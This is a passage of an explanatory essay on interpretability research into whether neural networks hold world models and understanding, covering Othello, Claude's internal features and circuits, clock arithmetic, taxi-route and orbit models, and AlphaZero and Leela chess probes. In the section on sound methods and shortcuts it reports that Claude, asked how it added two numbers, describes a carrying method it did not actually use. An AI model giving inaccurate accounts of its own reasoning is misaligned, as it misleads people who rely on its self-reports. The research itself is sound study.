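In the numerical example, taking α = 1 turns (1, −1, 2) into (2, 1, 1). The probe's score rises from −2.5 to 3.5, so a white disc becomes a black one. In the real network, flipping a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc gave 0.02.

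These results rule out the network's representation of the board being just a by-product, because changing a by-product would not change the predicted moves. Crude interference with the network cannot explain the results either, because it would make the predictions worse in general without making them fit one particular different board.

### Seven more models and a formal definition

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to models with about seven billion weights. With the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the top choice was illegal between 34% and 77% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello. The models had more trouble producing two moves in a row, and made errors 22% to 37%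 of the time even after training on all the championship games.

Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a linear transformation could turn one model's vectors into another's for the same games, rather than probing for the board. The similarity after the transformation ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence than the probes gave, and as a counterexample to the arguments of Harnad and of Bender and Koller about grounding. It seems weaker than the probe evidence, because the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Two models can also resemble each other without resembling the board. The study does show that more than one design of network can learn the legal moves.

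Some of the argument about such results comes from loose use of the term "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a formal definition. Let *s* be the state of the world, here a game in progress, and let α(*s*) be the data that the network receives, here the list of moves. (This α has nothing to do with the multiplier above.) The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the data into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there are simple functions *g* and φ such that

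φ(*s*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*s*)))

Here φ(*s*) is a simplified description of the world, such as which discs are on which squares, and *g* is a probe. The equation requires the probe to recover the right description from the network's activity. The probe has to be simple, because a complex one could compute the description even if the network had not.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the description directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if the description determines some aspect of the output. In Othello, knowledge of who owns each disc counts as learned, but knowledge of which squares are empty doesn't, because a square outside the centre is empty until it appears in the list of moves. The board is also emergent, since different boards can allow the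 same moves, and the interventions are evidence that it is causal.

By this definition, a program that looked up every position of noughts and crosses in a table would have no world model, however well it predicted the game. But the definition does not require a network to simulate what would happen after a move. It also allows the equation to hold approximately, so a network can have a world model and also use unreliable shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg prefer their question to whether a network "understands" because experiments can answer theirs.

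### A board computed from many local rules

A person following a game would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues note that the network would need about 60 layers to do this, one for each move. It has eight, so it has to compute the board state in some other way.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, one of the network's simple units, that earlier researchers had found. It responds when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's record of who holds B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who moved. This is often right, because a disc on A4 often traps its neighbours in that row. It can be wrong if A4 trapped discs only in another direction, and then other parts of the network have to correct it.

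To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in a later layer. They then silenced the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs making a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore affect the output, but the network often has other ways to reach the same answer.

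Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves before it has correctly computed the whole board. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough to predict the legal moves. Changing the encoded board in these late positions still changed the predicted moves, though. Measured against the legal moves on the changed board, the predictions had an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the change.

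Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that such models learn only as much of the board as they need. They trained a model further to output the whole board. When it got the board wrong, its version often still allowed the same legal moves as the true one. This conflicts less with the accurate probes than it appears to, because a probe that is right about 99.6% of squares gets all 64 right only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of the time if its errors are independent. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that models tend to confuse boards that allow the same moves because training most directly favours whatever helps to predict the next move.

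In another test, Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained models on a few labelled examples. A model that relied on the board should give the same label whenever different moves lead to the same board. A network of the same general type as Li and colleagues' scored 0.70 after learning Othello, where 1 is perfect, and so did one that started from random weights. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board for a new task. This result does not conflict with the interventions, which tested how a network does the task it was trained for.

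The choice of training games also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts an earlier finding that a model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became illegal. Random games include many positions that experts avoid, so a network trained on them is more likely to learn rules that hold in every position. Cao and colleagues found that the model trained on random games gave illegal moves a low total probability, though it rose to 7.1% by move 58.

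The local rules compute the board, among other things, so their presence does not show that the encoded board is an illusion. But they may fail in positions that were rare in training, whereas a single general procedure for turning discs over would work in every position.

### From Othello to language

The Othello model is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only surface statistics. It received only form, in Bender and Koller's sense, and learned to track a board that its input never showed. But what it tracks is structure, meaning which squares lie in line with each other and which player owns each one. The training would have been identical if people had produced the same moves by turning over coins in a field, so the experiment does not show that the network's states are about discs on a board.

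The result also doesn't show that the trained model could learn another game. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, cited it as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that the network uses a learned representation of the board, but compares this to using a map, which someone can do very well without being able to make one.

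Othello is also unusually favourable to this kind of learning. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, the moves and the rules together determine exactly one board. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes, and some of it is false. Researchers probing a general language model also have no complete list of what it should represent. Even in Othello, where each square has only three possible states, the first linear probes failed because "black" and "white" were the wrong labels. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most "local" world models in general-purpose systems, which apply only to some of the subjects a system deals with.

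## What has been found inside large language models

The researchers who probed the Othello network knew what to look for, but with a general language model, researchers must first find patterns in its activity and then work out what each one stands for. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort the results into three tiers, based on the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. In their terms, a model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing by representing them in the same way. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding if it connects its concepts in ways that match the facts, and principled understanding if it has found a general method that connects many separate facts.

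### Concepts as directions

The vector that a layer produces for a token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think the model represents a concept as a direction in this space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. They call such a direction a feature. The "mine" and "yours" directions in the Othello network were features in this sense.

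Models appear to have many more features than dimensions. This is possible because the directions that represent features don't have to be at right angles. Moving 10 units along one direction changes the position along another by 0 units if they are 90 degrees apart, and by 10 × cos 80° ≈ 1.7 units if they are 80 degrees apart. A model can tolerate some of this interference because only a few features matter in any one passage, and its layers filter out weak signals. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It makes models hard to interpret because each neuron contributes to many unrelated features.

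To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce a layer's activity after passing it through a much larger layer of its own. Training penalises the network for using more than a few of the larger layer's units at once. Each unit then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, which researchers identify by looking at the text that activates the unit most.

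Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found millions of features. One responded when the input named the Golden Gate Bridge, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. It responded only weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The researchers then held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of its usual reply that it was an AI and had none. It also brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge.

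The range of inputs that activate the feature is good evidence that the model represents the bridge itself and not just the words for it. Amplifying the feature shows that it also affects what the model writes. But amplification is a crude intervention, and it doesn't show how the model uses the feature when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco. Millière and Buckner describe an intervention closer to normal use, in which researchers erased a model's information about whether a noun was singular or plural. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been using that information.

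Sparse autoencoders also have faults. Beckmann and Queloz note that they can split one concept among several units, and that some of the features they find fail on new text. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues extracted interpretable features from networks with random weights. A unit that seems to respond to a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model represents that concept until someone has tested whether the unit responds to anything else and whether changing it changes the output.

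### How a model links facts

Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to lie in a part of each layer that comes after attention, called the multilayer perceptron. It spreads the vector over a larger set of units, filters out the weakly active ones, and adds the result back to the vector. Beckmann and Queloz give a simplified example in which one unit stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. When that unit is active, its outgoing weights might add

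0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

In a real model, the same weights do this for many features at once. Researchers who altered these components confirmed that they do most of the recalling, usually while the model is processing the subject's name. Attention then carries the recalled facts to later tokens, where the model uses them.

A weight that links the bridge to San Francisco is more general than an entry in Block's table of conversations, because the table needed a separate entry for every wording, while the link works for any wording that activates the feature. Other parts of the model can also use the result. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Queloz and Beckmann recount that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming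 a capital. A shortcut also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, and both routes contribute to the answer.

The Dallas finding comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained substitute components that reproduce the model's calculations with only a few units active at a time. They then calculated how much each active unit contributed to later ones and drew a diagram of these contributions. Each diagram covers a single prompt and leaves out whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce.

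One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Claude had to name one other symptom to ask about, and its first choice was visual disturbances. The diagram showed the symptoms activating features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and those features activating ones for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis. In this case at least, the answer depended on a diagnosis and not just on which words often occur together.

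Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude plans rhymes. They gave it a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed these features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". Claude had therefore chosen a word several tokens ahead and composed the line to reach it. Training a model to predict the next token evidently doesn't prevent it from planning further ahead, although here the plan covered only one line.

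### From memorising to a general method

Some groups of components, which researchers call circuits, carry out a procedure that works for any content. One simple circuit completes repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Michael Jordan" and "Michael" comes up again, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely. One attention component has already marked "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael", and a later one locates the marked token and copies it. The circuit works equally well on random tokens that have never occurred together before.

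Researchers found a more impressive general method partly by accident. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that a small network had memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones. One of them forgot to stop the training before going on holiday, and returned to find that the network had become good at the new examples too. They called this sudden improvement "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

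Neel Nanda, who also studied the Othello network, led a group that worked out what one such network had learned. The network was trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 positions past a full turn, so the answer is 13. Nobody gave the network this rule. It received each number as a separate token and had to learn the answers from examples.

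The network had learned to represent each number as an angle, with each increase of 1 adding 360° ÷ 113 ≈ 3.186°. The number 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Adding the angles gives 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13 (13 × 3.186° ≈ 41.4°). Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the network doesn't need a separate subtraction step.

Internally, the network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines them using the rules that students learn in trigonometry:

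cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

Here *a* and *b* are the two angles. For 55 and 71, the first rule gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.75, and the second gives about 0.66. The point (0.75, 0.66) lies at 41.4°, which is the correct angle.

The network then has to turn this point back into a number. It gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles at once. On some of these, each step covers a much larger angle, which separates neighbouring numbers but brings some distant ones together. Suppose that a second circle turns 40 times as fast as the first:

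| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| 61 | −0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Only 13 scores the full 2, but 16 is still close. Adding more circles widens the gap, and the network used five.

To see how the method developed, Nanda's group switched off parts of the network at different stages of training. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the circuit while still relying on memory. A training penalty for large weights, like the last term in AlphaZero's formula, eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only during this last stage, although the network had been learning the method gradually.

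Beckmann and Queloz regard this circuit as a clear case of principled understanding, because one true principle replaced a list of separate facts and gave correct answers to new sums. The network was therefore not only repeating examples. Its understanding is very narrow, though. Its weights do not change after training, so it could not switch to a clock with 114 positions. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallized" understanding and distinguish it from the "fluid" kind, which involves finding a new principle for a new problem, as the abstract grid puzzles require.

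Larger models use similar methods. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which found that the same 28 neurons handle ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. For eight months after June, the model turns June into 6 and calculates 8 + 6 = 14, then later layers turn 14 into month 2, which is February. The model adds using circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, not the 12-position circle the researchers had expected for months. On the circle with 5 positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle with 20, each has its own position. Since the same neurons do all these sums, the model seems to have learned something about addition in general.

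### The taxi routes

A model can predict accurately without having found the right principle, or even the right facts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and the turns between them. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random wandering. The models nearly always chose a legal next turn, and one found the shortest path 97% of the time when the pair of start and destination was not in its training data.

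However, choosing legal moves can be easy. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random and kept no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore devised a harder test for the taxi models, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 or less, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

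The researchers also drew the street map that the random-route model's directions implied. The map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one. When the researchers forced detours at about one turn in ten, fewer than a tenth of the routes from the models trained on shortest routes remained valid. The random-route model did much better, but still failed about half the time when they forced three turns in four and always picked the turn the model rated lowest.

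Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route model and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they changed its record of the taxi's location in 200 tests to a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections. The model also has a feature that tracks the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. Removing it left the turns legal but made it hard for the model to reach distant places.

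Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the model represents the street map well but sometimes misidentifies its current location. The features for thousands of intersections overlap, and on long journeys the signal for the correct intersection can become weaker than the signal for another. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar features. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of ordinary routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. For routes with detours, it rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%.

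This corrects the earlier conclusion about one model without overturning the study. The random-route model still sometimes gives impossible directions. Beckmann and colleagues also found much weaker maps in the models trained on shortest routes, where they could read the position with 90% accuracy for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Those models had learned to give excellent directions without learning most of the map. As with Othello, models learned the rules of the domain better from varied random data than from expert data.

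### The planetary orbits

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues used planets instead of taxis. Their model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Newton explained such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The researchers tested whether the model would apply this law when predicting forces. The best-matching formula they found for its predictions made no physical sense.

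Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network could likewise fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats Kepler's discovery as a gain in understanding because it replaced tables of observations with a simple geometric model. A network that fitted ellipses would therefore understand something about orbits, but not why planets follow them.

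In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens began with random vectors, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and after training on 20 billion tokens it had learned this only roughly. The resulting errors in position also cause errors in distance, which Newton's law depends on.

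Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. Their models then learned to fit ellipses. To get forces, they also had to limit how many past positions a model could see. Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its last two, approximately as

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ − *GM*(Δ*t*)² *r*ₜ/|*r*ₜ|³

where *r*ₜ is the position relative to the sun at time *t*, *M* is the sun's mass and Δ*t* is the time between positions. Models that saw only the most recent positions developed internal representations of force, while those that saw a long history went on fitting ellipses.

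Training on prediction can therefore lead a network to represent forces, but it doesn't do so reliably. Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted the network to find, and they based the network's design on a general fact about that law, that only the recent past matters. Researchers looking for an unknown law would have less information to guide their design. The original test may also have been unfair, because it involved training the model further before examining it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that such training can corrupt the physics a model has already learned.

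### Sound methods and shortcuts in one model

A language model often uses several methods for the same task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is about 92, while another uses the last digits to determine that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but 95 is the only number that fits both. If someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it used.

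Queloz and Beckmann call models "polyphonic" because they combine many such mechanisms with nothing controlling them all. Sometimes a bad mechanism determines the output. Researchers found a circuit that correctly detects whether an argument is logically valid, but circuits that respond to plausibility can override it. The model is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being fruit than one about apples being institutions. In another study, models made mistakes in matching brackets even though they contained mechanisms that did it reliably. Strengthening those mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

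A model can also classify text accurately by relying on the wrong features. A version of GPT-2 learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, in data where certain actors' names tended to occur in one kind or the other. The model classified the reviews reliably, but often by the actor's name. Replacing that name with one associated with the opposite kind of review often changed the classification.

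These cases make it risky to draw conclusions about the whole model from one mechanism. Finding a shortcut doesn't show that the model lacks a sound method, because the shortcut may be part of one, as it is in Claude's addition. The lack of a known circuit doesn't show that the model is guessing, either. Xi Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, each time discouraging the search from reusing connections it had already found. They found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable.

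Some failures occur because a model doesn't use its abilities at the right time. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study in which Constantin Venhoff and colleagues examined a model trained to reason in writing. Its reasoning consisted of a few moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, which the pretrained model it came from could already make. When the researchers trained a simple program to choose the next move and adjust the pretrained model's activity accordingly, most of the gap between the two models disappeared. If this is typical, much of what later training adds is better control over abilities the model already had from pretraining.

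### From representation to understanding

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) argue that a model may fall short of understanding even if it has an accurate internal record of some part of the world and uses it to get correct answers. Their reason is that a model that tracks states may miss explanations. To illustrate the difference, Douglas Hofstadter imagines a network of falling dominoes that works out whether 641 is prime, with one stretch that falls only if the network finds a divisor. If someone asks why that stretch is still standing, a perfect model of the dominoes could supply the answer that the ones before it never fell. The better answer is that 641 is prime, but a record of which dominoes are standing contains nothing about primes.

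The objection holds against inferring explanations from a record of states, such as the Othello board. It is weaker against the circuit for clock addition, because that circuit uses the principle that makes its answers correct. But using a principle is different from being able to give it as a reason, and that network cannot explain anything.

Wu distinguishes between using a map and being able to make one. He imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can find the shortest way between any two places, including routes that the mapmaker never considered. Each system is then told which of the 15 possible connections exist between six places in a new environment. One makes a new map from this information, but the other keeps the old one. No question about the original six places, however difficult, could have revealed this difference.

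Wu doesn't deny that the second system understands its map, but he argues that evidence that a system uses a representation isn't evidence that it can acquire new ones. The taxi model, for example, acquired its map during training, but afterward it might be unable to learn the streets of another city from a few reports. Testing this requires giving the trained model new information and seeing what it can do with it. The abstract puzzles do this on a small scale, so recent models' high scores on them are better evidence of mapmaking than any map found inside a network.

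The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) think it is a mistake to start with mechanisms. In *Going Whole Hog*, they defend the view that advanced language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. They start with ordinary descriptions of what the models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that we should take these literally. They then argue that some mental capacities require others. For example, a system that answers questions must know things, and one that knows things must have beliefs. They don't think the models' mistakes undermine this case, since people make mistakes too.

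This approach avoids holding machines to standards that people would fail, but it relies on links between abilities that we know mainly from people. Those links may not hold in models. Claude, for example, explained its addition by describing a method it had not used. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people also misdescribe how they think. But the more often a model has one of these abilities without the other, the less we can infer from its answers about what else it can do.

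Queloz and Beckmann want to keep the word "understand" but change what it implies. They say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it correctly applies "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls its output. Sound circuitry is a combination of features, connections and circuits that matches the structure of the subject well enough to give reliable answers. Two models can then differ in how deep their understanding is and in how strongly it controls what they do. The random-route taxi model has a fairly deep understanding of Manhattan, but that understanding controls its behaviour only weakly.

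Queloz and Beckmann's definition fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no, and the doctor with a puzzling patient could learn from it what she would need to know. But it may be too broad. A pocket calculator also has circuits that match the structure of arithmetic and control its output, and few people would say that it understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that it does, but only in a very limited way. Searle would say that they were no longer talking about understanding.

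The definition is also hard to apply to current models. The detailed findings come mostly from small networks or older models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Queloz and Beckmann treat these findings as proof of what larger models could contain, and note that developers' reports on new models increasingly include tests of particular features and circuits. They accept that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer fully, but argue that studying how a model does one type of task may often be enough. When nobody can look inside a model, testers can still give it unfamiliar cases or check whether its answers change when only the wording does. Queloz and Beckmann regard such results as hints rather than conclusive evidence.

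## What self-play systems represent about their games

A human concept found inside a language model may be there only because people wrote the training text. To rule out this explanation, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose a system that was trained without human games and was not rewarded for playing like a person. If AlphaZero's network represents king safety, it must have learned to do so from self-play.

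AlphaZero's input lists where each type of piece stands, so a probe that can count the bishops shows very little about what the network has learned. The interesting concepts are those that take more than a simple count to compute from the position.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network

McGrath and colleagues, whose group included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, treat a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One of the simplest is the bishop pair:

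*c*(position) = 1 if the player has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise

More complicated concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with human-written rules for judging positions. These include material (the value of the pieces on each side), mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether there is a fork.

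They then trained linear probes to read each concept from each of the network's 20 layers, at many points in a training run of a million steps. The test positions came from human games, but AlphaZero was not trained on those games. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and the researchers added a penalty that made each probe rely on only a few of them, which made it harder for the probe to work out the concept itself. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw input.

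The researchers scored most concepts on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At first, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall judgement of a position. They did better after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps on, probes of the tenth layer scored above 0.75. The bishop pair was clearest in the middle to late layers, very late in training, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

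The deeper the layer, the more accurately a linear probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate. The network was therefore computing what the opponent could do next, a simple form of looking ahead. Probe accuracy for the overall threat score peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

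*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in another chess network, which has 270 million weights. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift towards "alien" representations. That may be right, but the probes may also have been trained on the wrong labels, as the first Othello probes were.

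To find out which concepts went with the network's own judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its estimate of the result, *v*, from the concept scores alone:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w* · *c* + *b*)

Here *c* is the list of scores, *w* gives each concept a weight, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Material was the first concept to get a substantial weight, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values beginners learn from books.

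Before seeing any of these measurements, Kramnik looked at 100 games between each pair of successive versions and reached similar conclusions. The version from 16,000 training steps misjudged exchanges and lost pieces, while the one from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material. The main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 the program could judge much better which attacks would succeed. The match between his assessment and the probe results makes it more likely that the probes were detecting knowledge the program used.

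AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players' choices widened over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Chance also affected which moves it came to prefer. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two training runs settled on one reply for Black and two on another, each with a probability between 85% and 93%. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory. The concepts, by contrast, developed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the probing on a second run.

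McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The network might represent something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. Unlike the researchers who intervened on the Othello board, they did not intervene on the concepts, partly because chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

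### Encoding a concept and using it in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether a network that encodes a concept also uses it. They studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a nine-by-nine board of hexagonal cells. Players take turns filling cells. Black wins by joining the top of the board to the bottom with an unbroken chain, and White by joining the left to the right.

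Hex players learn to recognise useful patterns. One is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would join them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

For each of nine concepts, the researchers trained probes on 2,500 boards. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. They counted only the accuracy that remained after subtracting the probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards. By this measure, the network encoded most of the concepts well.

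They then built 100 test boards for each concept. On the boards for bridges and similar patterns, the opponent was about to win, and the program could win only by completing its own connection. By the end of training it could use all of these patterns to win.

The program did worse with cells that nobody should fill. A "dead" cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a "captured" cell is one that a player can make dead. At the end of training, the program still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests designed for them. The probes also detected these concepts less clearly.

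Training rewards the program only for winning, so it isn't penalized for a wasted move that doesn't change the result. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program may therefore be indifferent to wasted moves, though a person who played this way might seem not to have understood the game. The tests show that what the program learned depended on what affected its results, and that this can differ from what human players find worth knowing.

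Early in training, the program also used patterns such as the bridge in play before probes could detect them in its network. The search found the right moves first, and the network learned the concepts later, as it was trained to match the search.

Lovering and colleagues found that encoding a pattern and using it usually go together. They did not test whether mistakes in recognising a pattern lead to mistakes in using it, so it remains open whether one causes the other.

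### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero's search looks ahead because programmers wrote it to do so. The network might also look ahead by itself, or it might choose good moves just by recognising shapes, as a player can spot a knight fork from the arrangement of the pieces. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They removed its search and studied only its policy network, which gives each move a probability. The network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version. A similar network playing without search is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best players.

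Leela's network is built like a language model, but with the 64 squares of the board in place of tokens. Each square has its own vector in each of the 15 layers, so researchers can change the information stored at one square without changing the rest.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move each. They discarded the puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, since these might only require recognising simple shapes. They also discarded the ones Leela got wrong, since there would be no reason to expect its network to represent the correct continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40.

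In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to take it. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers call this the third move because they count each player's turn separately. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If Leela chose the knight move for that reason, it should have some record of what will happen on h4.

They looked for this record with a kind of intervention called activation patching:

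1. Run Leela on the puzzle and note the probability it gives to the right move.
2. Make one small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that this move no longer works. Choose a change that the small network hardly reacts to, because its importance is then unlikely to be obvious from simple shapes.
3. Run Leela on the changed board and save the vectors for every square and layer.
4. Run Leela on the original puzzle again, but replace the vector for one square in one layer with the saved one.
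5. See how far the probability of the right move falls, then repeat the procedure for other squares and layers.

If the probability falls a lot, the original vector contained something the network needed. In the example, the researchers had changed the board at h6, and this square mattered most in the early layers. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, from which the network reads its choice of move. In the middle layers, it was h4, although h4 was the same on both boards and no piece had moved there yet.

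The same thing happened across the whole set. Replacing the vector for the third move's square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are another way of writing a probability *p*:

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^1.88) ≈ 13%. The effect depends on the starting probability, and the same subtraction would lower 90% to about 58%.

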